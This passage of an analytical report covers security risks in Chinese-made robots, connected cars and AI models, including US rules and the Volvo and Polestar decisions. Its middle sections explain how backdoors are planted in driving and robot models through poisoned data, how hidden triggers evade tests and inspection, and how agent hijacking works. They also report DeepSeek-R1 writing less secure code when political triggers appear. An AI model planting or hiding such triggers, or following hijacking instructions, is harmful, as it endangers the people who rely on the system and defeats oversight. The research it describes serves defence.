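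Both papers go well beyond this evidence in places. They call the robot a "trojan horse" and describe how it could record meetings, because its microphones and camera feed data to programs inside the robot and it has software for streaming video to the cloud. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues showed that the robot sent battery readings and was able to send sound and pictures, but they concede that their limited inspection could not confirm that the audio and video channels were used for surveillance.

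The small amount of data is also evidence against video. Mayoral-Vilches counted 187,378 bytes sent to one server and 27,301 to the other, about 215 kilobytes in ten minutes. That is enough for a few seconds of video at ordinary quality. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the first server, but at that rate the robot would have sent it about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, some 400 times the amount counted for that server. That rate may be the connection's momentary speed rather than its average.

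The byte count does not completely clear the robot of suspicion. Two or three status reports would account for less than 15 of the 215 kilobytes, and the published breakdown does not explain the rest. The voice-chat program also had a separate connection to a third server. Conversation transcripts are small enough to send over that connection without attracting attention, so monitoring its traffic for longer while people talk near the robot would be more informative than counting battery reports again.

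Alias Robotics promotes its own security software in both papers, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings. But it also called the Unitree G1's protection probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot and gave it a B+. Alias Robotics told Unitree about the findings before publishing them. Unitree's statement of 29 September, ten days after the longer report, mentioned security vulnerabilities and network problems only in general terms.

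### Carelessness or intent

Most of what researchers found in Unitree's robots looks like carelessness. A spy would not want the robot dogs' cameras open to everyone on the internet, including rival spies and reporters. The Bluetooth flaw gave Unitree no access it could not get more easily through software updates, and it exposed robots inside China too. Young companies often add a remote-support tool during development and forget to remove it.

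The strongest evidence of intent is that Unitree installed CloudSail in a product for sale, made it start automatically and told nobody. Whether it was a backdoor depends on whether Unitree meant to hide it or just never documented it, which can't be determined from the software alone. The company's slow replies fit either explanation. The G1's encrypted settings and self-restarting programs make it hard to stop the robot from sending reports. Mayoral-Vilches takes this as a sign that Unitree wanted to stop owners from interfering, but companies also encrypt settings to protect trade secrets, and robots need to restart programs that crash.

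Makris wondered whether Unitree was introducing such flaws on purpose or through carelessness, and considered both equally bad. He is right for a laboratory with secrets to protect. The difference matters more to a regulator, because inspections and fines can push a careless company to improve, while a company acting on orders would learn to hide the flaws better.

### Restrictions on foreign-made robots

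On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List. According to Pillsbury, the term means ground robots over 4.4 pounds that have sensors, a network connection and software that controls their movement or data collection. The term excludes road vehicles, fixed factory arms and medical devices. The rule names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China. The same notice restricted foreign-made power inverters with remote connections, partly because foreign companies might turn them off.

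The agencies behind the decision warned that hostile actors could use robots' data to watch Americans or could take control of the robots. The passages the FCC quoted in its notice do not refer to tests of any particular robot. Foreign makers can ask the Pentagon to exempt a model, so a company with a safe product at least has a way to argue its case.

As with drones, the rule blocks new models but lets authorized ones stay on sale. Until January 2029, the FCC also lets existing robots receive software updates that protect consumers. Without these updates, owners would have no way to fix flaws like those in the G1.

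*China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Unitree warned investors its future models might be kept out of the American market, though its main existing products could stay on sale. Analysts quoted in the article predicted that the FCC rule would slow American robotics research. They have an obvious reason to say so, but Unitree's basic G1 costs about $13,500, and laboratories that rely on cheap robots may struggle to replace it. Humanoid.guide relays a report that the Pentagon linked Unitree to Chinese military technology in June 2026.

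The European Union's rules for robots apply regardless of where a robot was made. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also meet security requirements and fix flaws during a support period. These rules would put pressure on a company that stops answering researchers, but would do less about data that a robot sends by design, which mainly falls under European privacy law. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the G1 breaks that law because it sends data without consent or notice. A regulator would first have to decide whether the data is personal, which is doubtful for battery voltages but much clearer for a transcript of what someone said to the robot.

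## Experiments on hidden triggers in driving and robot models

Researchers could find CloudSail in Unitree's robot dog because it was a separate program. A hidden behavior in a neural network would arise from the same numbers that produce the network's normal behavior, and nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to rule it out. Researchers have therefore planted hidden behaviors in driving and robot models to learn how reliably the behaviors work and whether ordinary tests reveal them.

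### How a trained model can hide a behavior

A neural network turns camera images into a path or a movement by multiplying and adding numbers in many layers. Its learned settings are called weights, and a driving or robot model may have billions of them. Training software runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Volkswagen's engineers had to write their check for a straight steering wheel in code, where outsiders could later find it, but in a network the same rule would be a faint pattern across many weights.

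Attackers can plant such a rule by tampering with some of the training examples, which is called data poisoning. If a small share of the examples pair an unusual object with a harmful action, the network can reduce its error by learning both the normal task and the exception. It then behaves normally unless that object, the trigger, appears. Someone with access to the finished model can get a similar result by changing the weights directly.

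*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that predict the future before they act, describes the stages of such a backdoor. It stays dormant through training and validation, until an ordinary-looking object, sign or situation activates it, then causes a wrong prediction or movement. If the machine keeps learning from its own experience, it may store the harmful result as a normal event, which strengthens the backdoor.

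### Three experiments from 2026

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about street scenes. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall in the picture with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. The backdoor inserted the attackers' text into the answer.

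In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a driving system made of two networks. One predicts the next few frames of video, and the other plans the car's path from that prediction. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, and tampered training clips taught the video network to predict that such riders vanish.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The trigger was a blue cup on the table. When the cup was there, the arm was supposed to ignore its instructions and put the cup on a white plate.

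| Experiment | Tested on | Tampered share of data | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded street scenes | 2.5 to 10 percent | Attackers' text in 75 to 100 percent of answers | Attackers' text in at most 0.56 percent of answers; most quality scores rose |
| Shuai and colleagues | Recorded driving clips | 5 percent | Rider vanished and planned path was unsafe in 86.2 percent of tests (clean model: 12.5 percent) | Prediction and planning scores slightly better than the clean model's |
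| Huang and colleagues | Real robot arm | About 1 percent | Attackers' task completed in 46 of 80 trials; instructed task failed in 72 | Instructed task completed in 60 percent of trials (clean model: 62.5 percent) |

An engineer comparing these models with clean ones on ordinary tasks would have found nothing alarming. On the robot arm, the poisoned and clean models differed by two trials out of 80. In both driving studies, the poisoned model often scored better than the clean one, so a buyer who chose by test scores might have picked it. Wang and colleagues believe their model improved because the tampered examples taught it to ignore irrelevant backgrounds. But three cruder attacks they ran for comparison also raised many of the scores, so the extra training may explain the improvement instead.

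Graffiti was a much weaker trigger than the translated question. Averaged over the three shares of tampered data, graffiti alone worked in 30 percent of tests on the smaller model and about 12 percent on the larger one, while the translated question alone worked in 85 and 95 percent, respectively. An attacker who could add graffiti but had no control over the language of the questions would therefore usually have failed. Every success rate at a single setting is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests that each was measured on only about 20 triggered questions.

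*BadDreamer* is more troubling because the fault is in the video model that predicts the road ahead. Shuai and colleagues did not tamper with the planning network or the driving paths it learned from. The network planned a reasonable path for an empty road because the prediction it received wrongly showed one. An inspector who examined only the planning network and its training data would have found nothing wrong. Developers often adapt video models that somebody else has trained, so a carmaker in a friendly country could import such a fault without knowing it.

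Liu, Chen and colleagues describe two ways the damage could spread. Companies use video-predicting models to generate artificial training clips, so many other models could learn false lessons from one poisoned model's clips. Companies also use these models to check whether a planned movement is safe, and a corrupted prediction could make a dangerous movement look safe.

The yellow rider was a fairly imprecise trigger, however. A rider in blue set off the full failure in 24.6 percent of tests, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 percent. People would probably notice the fault quickly in a Chinese city, where riders for the delivery company Meituan wear yellow. A useful trigger has to be rare wherever people test the car but easy to produce when and where the attack happens.

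Other researchers have tested triggers that are harder to notice. *FlowHijack* (2026) used ordinary states of a scene, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, in simulation and with a real robot arm. *State Backdoor* (2026) put the trigger in the recorded position of the robot's arm, so searching the camera images for a suspicious object would miss it. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used a pattern of movement by nearby vehicles. Between 10 and 40 percent of the data in that experiment was tampered with, and patterns involving more vehicles needed a larger share.

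The share of tampered data that attackers need appears to be falling. When Huang and colleagues limited a method from *AttackVLA* (2025) to 1 percent tampered data, it completed the attackers' task in 11 to 18 percent of simulated runs, depending on the robot model. Their own method did so in 75 to 80 percent.

### From the laboratory to a deployed car

None of these experiments involved a moving car. Shuai and colleagues tested a single open-source system on clips from one front camera, so the path it planned never changed what the camera recorded next. In a real car, the rider would keep getting closer and the system would make new predictions many times a second. Many cars also have radar and an emergency braking function that could stop the car even if the planner made a mistake. The robot arm was also far from a finished product, since it failed four in ten ordinary tasks.

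Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, surveyed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defenses up to August 2026. Much of the testing was in simulation. Among the backdoors they list, BadVLA and GoBA also worked on real robots, while DropVLA and SilentDrift were tested only in simulation. The researchers warn that the number of papers on an attack reflects research interest, not real-world danger. They also conclude that good performance on clean tasks is no basis for trust, because attackers design backdoors to preserve it.

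An outsider could probably do less to somebody else's car than the experiments suggest. Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the training process and some of the data, which few outsiders do. But a rival supplier does, and it could also test the trigger on its own cars and build the emergency brake. It would also have easier options, such as putting a stop command in an ordinary software update. The supplier would have most reason to hide the command in a neural network if inspectors were reading the rest of the software.

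### What ten million test miles show

Suppose a company drives a car ten million miles without a serious failure. If failures happen at random, with the same small probability *p* in each mile, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*) raised to the ten-millionth power. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10 million. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the car fails no more than about once every 3.3 million miles on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

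The calculation assumes that later miles will resemble the test miles, but an attacker with a secret trigger can make sure they don't. The trigger could be a 40-bit code, a string of 40 zeros and ones that someone could print as a pattern on a sign. There are 2⁴⁰ such codes, or about 1.1 trillion. If the car saw a new random code in every test mile, its chance of seeing the right one in ten million miles would be about one in 110,000. An even chance would take about 760 billion miles, which is what all American drivers together cover in nearly three months. The actual chance would be lower, because real roads don't display random codes.

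A clean safety record is good evidence about ordinary accidents, but it is almost no evidence of what will happen when somebody puts up a sign that acts as the trigger. Every car that passes the sign might then fail.

Testing can find a trigger that is simple enough. A 20-bit code has only about a million possibilities, so ten million random tries would almost certainly hit it. Objects such as a yellow rider turn up by chance, and testers can also search for a kind of object they suspect. But they have to guess the right kind of trigger, and few would have guessed the workshop condition that researchers reported in Newag's trains.

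### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases, a trigger that driving the car cannot reveal is also infeasible to find by analyzing the network. Their proofs concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

One proof shows how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from inspectors who can run the model but can't look inside it. The method relies on digital signatures, which also protect software updates. The attacker adds a check to the model. If the small details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. The attacker holds the private key, so they can slightly alter any input to carry a signature. An inspector who found even one input on which the clean and altered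 models disagreed would in effect have forged a signature. So if forging signatures is infeasible, finding the backdoor by running the model is too. An inspector who could look inside the model might notice the added check.

The other proof holds even if inspectors can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers only some simple kinds of network. In these networks, training adjusts only the last layer, and the weights before it stay fixed at random values. The attacker draws those values from a rigged source and then follows the normal training procedure. The rigged values contain a hidden structure that lets the attacker change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. To tell them apart from ordinary random numbers, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one kind of network,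 this problem is related to the lattice problems used in modern encryption, and for another it is finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

Under these assumptions, no practical method can certify every model as clean, even with full access. The limits of the proof matter just as much for a car buyer:

- **Network type.** The proof for inspectors with full access does not cover a large driving network in which training adjusts every layer. Such a network may be able to hide a backdoor equally well, but nobody has proved it here.
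- **Physical conditions.** The attacker must control small details of the input. That is easy with a digital file and much harder with a sign that a camera sees through rain from a changing distance.
- **Ordinary poisoning.** The backdoors in the experiments above have no cryptographic protection, so detectors may still find them.
- **Removal.** A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the answers can cancel small alterations, if the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes.
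- **Supervised training.** A buyer who supplied the random numbers and checked the training could block the attack that uses rigged ones. Few suppliers would agree to this.

### Detecting and removing known backdoors

Defenders have done well against a familiar kind of backdoor, which is triggered by a small patch in the image. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) monitor the inside of a robot's model while it works. They record clean runs to learn how the model's uncertainty normally varies across the image and from layer to layer. If the pattern becomes abnormal, their program looks for a small patch of the image that it can cover to restore the normal pattern, then paints over that patch so that the robot can continue.

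They tested the detector on two published attacks in simulation. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with the BadVLA trigger and all 2,000 with the trigger of INFUSE, an attack built to survive retraining. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. But by the rule of three, which gives a 95 percent confidence bound, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.15 percent. At that rate, a robot that did 2,000 tasks a day might stop for no reason about three times a day.

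Recovery was less reliable than detection. With the trigger in view, a real robot arm completed 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. *TrustVLA* raised this to 15 runs on one task and 24 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 when there was no trigger.

The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a rival supplier may not allow. Fu and colleagues claim success only against compact visual triggers, such as a patch or an object. Their claim excludes attackers who know about the defense and adapt to it, and triggers that the program cannot separate from the objects the robot is working with. An open drawer could be such a trigger if the robot's job is to close it. Fu and colleagues also knew what to look for, as did the researchers who searched engine programs for Volkswagen's trick.

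Attempts to remove a backdoor without locating the trigger have mostly failed:

| Method | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image or adding noise | BadVLA and INFUSE | No reduction in either attack |
| Resetting part of the weights | BadVLA | Attack still 99.9 percent effective on average |
| Resetting part of the weights | INFUSE | Attack still 60.1 percent effective on average |
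| Retraining on clean data for 5,000 steps | Huang and colleagues' attack, in simulation | Attackers' success fell from 86.4 to 73.4 percent; normal success fell from 95.2 to 90.2 percent |

The last result is especially discouraging for buyers, because retraining on trusted data is the obvious thing to try with a foreign model. Huang and colleagues suspect that part of the small improvement came from the robot becoming clumsier.

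### Tests of released Chinese language models

As far as public reports show, nobody has found a planted trigger in a Chinese driving or robot model on the market. The closest evidence concerns language models, which write text and computer code. Several Chinese companies publish their language models' weights, so outsiders can run the models and repeat each other's tests.

The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the testers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions with different trigger words, and ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. Some versions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025)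 reports that such topics made severe security flaws in the code up to 50 percent more likely in relative terms. Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code When Political Triggers Are Present* gives the normal rate as 19 percent, so the highest rate would be about 28 percent.

VentureBeat presented the finding as a supply-chain vulnerability that DeepSeek had created from China's censorship rules. CrowdStrike, as quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, was more cautious and called it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suspects accidental "emergent misalignment", in which training for one purpose changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas. A model that has learned to respond negatively to the words "Falun Gong" might also write worse code for a customer who uses them.

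In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, including on resistance to agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This is a serious weakness, but anyone can exploit it, including China's enemies, so it looks more like poor security than a deliberate backdoor for Beijing.

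CAISI also found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a larger set of questions, CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking better than the other Chinese models with public weights that it had evaluated.

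Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike is neutral, since part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI and CrowdStrike sells security products. But political bias in Chinese models is unsurprising, because Chinese regulations require it. The problem is also not limited to Chinese models. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's American company xAI.

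A biased answer can look like the work of a trigger, because in both cases a feature of the input changes the output. Kimi's answers changed with the language of the question, as did those of the model Wang and colleagues poisoned. The more likely explanation for Kimi is that its Chinese training text and China's censorship rules affect answers in Chinese most. The planted triggers in the experiments also had much larger effects. The yellow rider raised the failure rate to 86 percent, compared with 12.5 percent in a clean model, while political words raised the rate of flawed code from 19 percent to at most 28 percent. But the size of the effect does not settle the question, because a careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect that could pass for an accident. Tampered examples in the training data would be stronger evidence of a planted trigger, as would a precise and otherwise meaningless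 input that reliably caused one particular kind of harm.

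## Volvo approved, Polestar refused, and the bill on Chinese ownership

The Commerce Department's 2025 rule on connected vehicles restricts Chinese and Russian technology in cars sold in the United States. From model year 2027 it forbids software for automated driving and for the car's outside connections if the supplier is under Chinese or Russian control, and from model year 2030 it forbids such suppliers' communications hardware. It also bars a carmaker under Chinese control from selling connected cars in the country, even if the company writes all their software in California. To stay in the market, such a company needs a specific authorization, which the Commerce Department grants case by case. Volvo Cars and Polestar, Swedish carmakers that belong to China's Geely group, both asked for one. In announcements thirty days apart in 2026, Volvo said it had been approved and Polestar said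 it had been refused.

### What an applicant has to show

The text of the rule, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), part of the US government's online code of regulations, requires an application to cover at least these points:

- who the parties are and who ultimately owns them
- which hardware or software comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control, what it does and, if known, which models will contain it
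- how far the applicant can keep the Chinese or Russian government from getting access to the product or influencing its design
- which security standards the applicant follows, with supporting documents
- what other safeguards it proposes, such as validating the software or monitoring who has access to it

Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security weigh the proposed safeguards against the risk that someone could extract data from the car or operate it remotely. They may also consider whether they or a third party can check the applicant's security standards. If they approve an application, they can require audits, outside assessments or a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and who supplied each.

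An authorization normally lasts at least one model year, and the Bureau can change or withdraw it at any time. This addresses the fear of a harmful update better than a single inspection would, because the company has a continuing reason to behave. But withdrawing permission to sell new cars would not affect those already on the road.

The Bureau is supposed to decide within 90 days, though it can extend the deadline. A company it refuses has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who can decline to hold a hearing and whose decision is final. The Bureau does not publish its decisions. The public knows about the Volvo and Polestar decisions only because the companies announced them.

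### One factory, two answers

Volvo announced its authorization on 26 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Volvo Car Avoids US Ban on Connected Vehicles Tied to China* (2026) described it as an agreement with the Trump administration. Volvo said in a statement that it had held "constructive discussions" with officials about its "governance, technology and data security" (quoted in Brown, *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*, 2026). Volvo did not publish what it had promised.

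Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that Volvo confirmed it had needed permission because of its ownership, and said its American models must still meet the rule's specifications. This suggests that the authorization waives the restriction on Volvo's ownership but doesn't let Volvo use Chinese software that the rule forbids.

On 25 June Polestar said that the Commerce Department had refused it permission to sell new cars from model year 2027, though it could still sell its remaining stock and service existing cars. Volvo builds one of Polestar's two American models, the Polestar 3, at its plant in South Carolina. The car shares an assembly line and much of its hardware with the Volvo EX90 and, according to Polestar, runs the same software (Nedelea, *The U.S. Let Volvo Keep Selling Cars. Polestar Got A No*).

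| | Volvo Cars | Polestar |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved | Refused |
| Geely's stake | About 79 percent | A majority, through Geely and its affiliates |
| Stock exchange | Stockholm | Nasdaq |
| Production for the US | Includes its own plant in South Carolina | Polestar 3 at Volvo's plant; Polestar 4 in Busan, South Korea |
| Finances | More established, with a larger American business | Lost $383 million in the first quarter of 2026; has needed repeated injections of capital from Geely and its chairman, Li Shufu |

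The Commerce Department has not published the criteria that separated the two companies. Outsiders have offered several explanations, and none of them fits perfectly.

Brown notes that Polestar shares vehicle platforms and software with other Geely brands. This might explain a refusal for the Polestar 4, but it is a poor explanation for the Polestar 3 if that car really runs the same software as the EX90. Authorizations cover specific transactions, so the Bureau could have approved the Polestar 3 without the Polestar 4. However, the claim about identical software comes from Polestar, which has an interest in making the refusal look arbitrary. Cars with the same software can also carry different risks. The Bureau would have had good reason to treat the two companies differently if Geely's engineers in China could sign updates for Polestars but not for Volvos, or read data from one company's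 servers but not the other's. Neither company has published enough about its updates and data storage for outsiders to tell.

Governance is another possible reason. Both companies have outside shareholders, but Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models* describes Volvo as effectively controlled by Li, who founded Geely, and he is also Polestar's chairman. Polestar depends on Geely's money in a way that Volvo apparently does not, and a company that needs its owner's cash to survive would find it hard to refuse its owner's instructions. This is probably the best security argument for the decision, but the two companies differ only in degree, since an owner with 79 percent of Volvo could replace an uncooperative board there too.

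Economics may also help explain why Volvo was approved and Polestar refused. The Next Web's *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (2026) suggests that Volvo's longer presence in the United States may have helped, and notes that Volvo has spent more than a billion dollars expanding its South Carolina plant. Refusing Volvo could have endangered that plant. The rule does not list jobs among the things officials should consider, though its list of risks is explicitly incomplete. Much less was at stake in refusing Polestar. It made only 6 percent of its first-quarter sales in the United States, and Bloomberg's analysts estimated that the decision put about $250 million of its 2027 revenue at risk.

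Volvo may have offered more than Polestar. A company with few American sales has little reason to pay for audits and separate computer systems. Polestar's decision not to appeal fits this explanation, but Polestar may also have thought it hopeless to appeal to the department that had just refused it. In 2024, Polestar had warned that the rule would "effectively prohibit" it from selling in the United States, even if it built the cars there.

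The comparison shows that American assembly was not enough for approval. If both companies used the same software, the comparison also suggests that officials mainly judged the companies and their promises. The Bureau has some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of Volvo's safeguards might help an attacker, but it could still publish the general standard that Volvo met. Without a published standard, the next carmaker with a Chinese owner will not know what to change, and outsiders cannot check whether the decisions were based on security.

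### Ford's Chinese-built Lincoln

Ford imports a car from China, although it is under no Chinese control. Mannes and Shepardson reported in June that Ford and other carmakers were rushing to get authorization to keep selling models that had been on sale in the United States for years. Ford's model most obviously at risk is the Lincoln Nautilus, a luxury SUV it builds in China for American buyers.

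As far as public reports show, the Commerce Department had not announced a decision on Ford's request by early December 2026. The department's decisions are confidential, so the public may learn the result only if Ford announces it or the cars stop arriving.

If the problem is a Chinese supplier's software or modem, Ford can replace the supplier, and it can also move production. Neither would be enough for Polestar, which would have to find a new owner.

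### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Some members of Congress want to write the restrictions into law and make them stricter. Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 April. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced an identical bill in the House on 11 May, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the bill with the existing rule. The main differences were these:

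| | Existing rule | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | Also Iran and North Korea |
| Test for carmakers | Power to decide important matters, through a majority, a "dominant minority" or other means | More than 15 percent of shares, votes, board seats or other signs of control |
| Test for software and hardware suppliers | The same test of control | More than 25 percent |
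| Cars made or designed in a listed country | Banned if the maker, software or hardware fails the test | Banned, even with the communications equipment removed |
| Parts | Communications hardware | Also battery electronics, airbags and seat belts |
| Authorizations | Confidential | Public list of authorized items; 60 days' notice to Congress, which could block them |

The bill also defines covered software to include any machine-learning model that directly controls an automated driving system. Its definition of a connected vehicle drops the rule's exemption for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so the bill could eventually cover city buses like the ones in Oslo. But Akin Gump notes that the rule's current exclusions would stay in force until a review starting in 2030.

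The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote on 22 July. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, supported the bill but called its definition of hardware "overly broad", according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). He argued that the definition would push carmakers toward General Motors batteries costing about $5,000 more per vehicle, and that restricting batteries' wireless communications would be enough. General Motors makes batteries in Slotkin's state and, through a joint venture, in Moreno's. The committee voted 19 to 9 against an amendment that would have restored the rule's narrower definition.

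Including the battery electronics can be justified on security grounds, whatever the sponsors' motives, because Yutong's remote connection to the Oslo buses reached the battery controls. Cruz's narrower approach would block that route, but it would not stop a battery programmed in advance to fail on a certain date. Including seat belts is much harder to justify. So is banning Chinese cars with their communications equipment removed, unless the fear is that somebody will reinstall it.

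The sponsors say they also want to protect American industry. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Dingell complained of Chinese subsidies and unfair trade, and Moreno called Chinese cars "automotive fentanyl". A law can serve both security and industry, but the commercial aim probably explains some of the provisions that do little for security.

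### Why the 15 percent limit caught Mercedes-Benz

Chinese investors, including Geely and Beijing Automotive, own nearly 20 percent of Mercedes-Benz, which builds SUVs in Alabama and vans in South Carolina (Potter, *Mercedes-Benz Likely To Escape US Ban Despite Nearly 20 Percent Chinese Ownership*). Mercedes sold more than 343,000 vehicles in the United States in 2025 (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz Could Have Until 2030 To Comply With Chinese Ownership Regulations*). A bill aimed at Chinese carmakers would have banned all of those sales.

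Moreno told the committee that nobody would ever ban Mercedes. He pointed out that the provision would not take effect until 2030 and that companies could apply for waivers. Cruz still warned that the bill would not pass the full Senate with a fixed limit. He proposed and then withdrew an amendment to borrow the approach of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which weighs many factors when it reviews foreign stakes in American companies. Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, found that senators broadly agreed on keeping Chinese cars out but disagreed about the harm to European carmakers and the cost to American electric-car makers.

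Cruz's warning seems to have worked. On 20 November Moreno said that negotiators had changed the text to protect Mercedes, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Chinese Automakers Face Possible U.S. Ban* (2026). On 3 December Mercedes and the United Auto Workers union backed the ban, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US* (2026).

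### The December agreement

On 2 December, Moreno announced an agreement between the House and Senate sponsors, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). Moolenaar's committee published the sponsors' statements the next day. Slotkin called the agreement a deal in principle.

EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the latest House text. From 1 January 2027, the bill would ban cars designed or made primarily in one of the four countries, and cars made by a "foreign entity of concern". Software restrictions would begin with model year 2027 and hardware restrictions in 2030. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1.5 million, or five times the transaction's value if that is higher, and each further day would count as a new violation. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the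 commerce secretary certified that national security still required them.

Neither chamber had passed the bill by 5 December. The House may take it up in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

The bill's details matter most to Volvo. Under the bill as introduced, existing authorizations would stay valid until 2032 unless the Commerce Department revoked them. If that provision survives, Volvo could keep selling until then, but would afterward need a new authorization that Congress could block.

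### Ownership as a test of control

Lawmakers like to use ownership as a test partly because a lawyer can check it in an afternoon by reading the share register. Ownership also matters for future software updates, because an owner who appoints the board can probably have an update sent to the cars, whether they were built in Chengdu or South Carolina.

An ownership test alone would miss an American carmaker that bought its driving software from a company in Beijing, so the rule and the bill both test the software's origin separately. Other gaps are harder to close. Akin Gump points out that the bill's percentages count stakes held by Chinese companies but not by individual Chinese citizens, whom the existing rule can reach. A Chinese billionaire might therefore avoid the limit by moving his shares into his own name, though the bill's broad definition of a car's country of origin could still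 cover the company. Beijing can also pressure a carmaker with no Chinese shareholders if the company has factories or many customers in China.

The 15 percent limit also covers companies that China does not control. Mercedes's Chinese investors together hold only a minority stake, and there is no public sign that they could order its engineers to sign a harmful update. The existing rule handles this better because officials must ask whether an owner can actually decide important matters. However, they can reach different decisions on Volvo and Polestar without explaining why.

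A fixed limit is more predictable, but the sponsors changed this one after Mercedes, which has large American factories, turned out to exceed it. A carmaker as small as Polestar could hardly have expected them to do the same for it. The number is also arbitrary. Mercedes would have met the original limit if its Chinese investors had sold about a quarter of their shares, yet the same engineers would still have written its software and the same people would still have held its signing keys.

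## China's limits on Tesla, and Chinese cars kept off military sites

Tesla is obviously an American company, and Chinese officials have had to deal with that since it began building cars in Shanghai in 2019. The United States banned Chinese connected cars, but China let Tesla sell to any buyer while telling the company where to keep its data and barring owners from driving in certain places.

### The military ban and its spread

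The Chinese military barred Teslas from its complexes in March 2021 over concerns about their cameras, according to Reuters' *Tesla cars banned from China's military complexes on security concerns* (2021), which cited two people who had seen the notices. A picture of one order, from a military housing complex, went viral. The order's stated reason was that the cars' cameras and ultrasonic sensors could expose the location of targets, according to South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk denies Tesla cars are being used for spying in China*. The cameras were presumably the main worry, since ultrasonic parking sensors measure distances of only a few meters.

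Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied the next day that the authorities would shut Tesla down if its cars spied in China or anywhere else, according to Fox Business' *Musk says Tesla would be shut down if its cars spied*. Newag made a similar argument about its trains, but the argument was stronger for Tesla because it had a factory in China that the police could act against. It did not address what was most likely to worry a Chinese general, which was that the American government might secretly order Tesla to spy. Tesla also claimed that its onboard cameras were off outside North America, Fortune (2021) reported. It probably meant the cabin camera, because the driving software needs images of the road from the exterior cameras.

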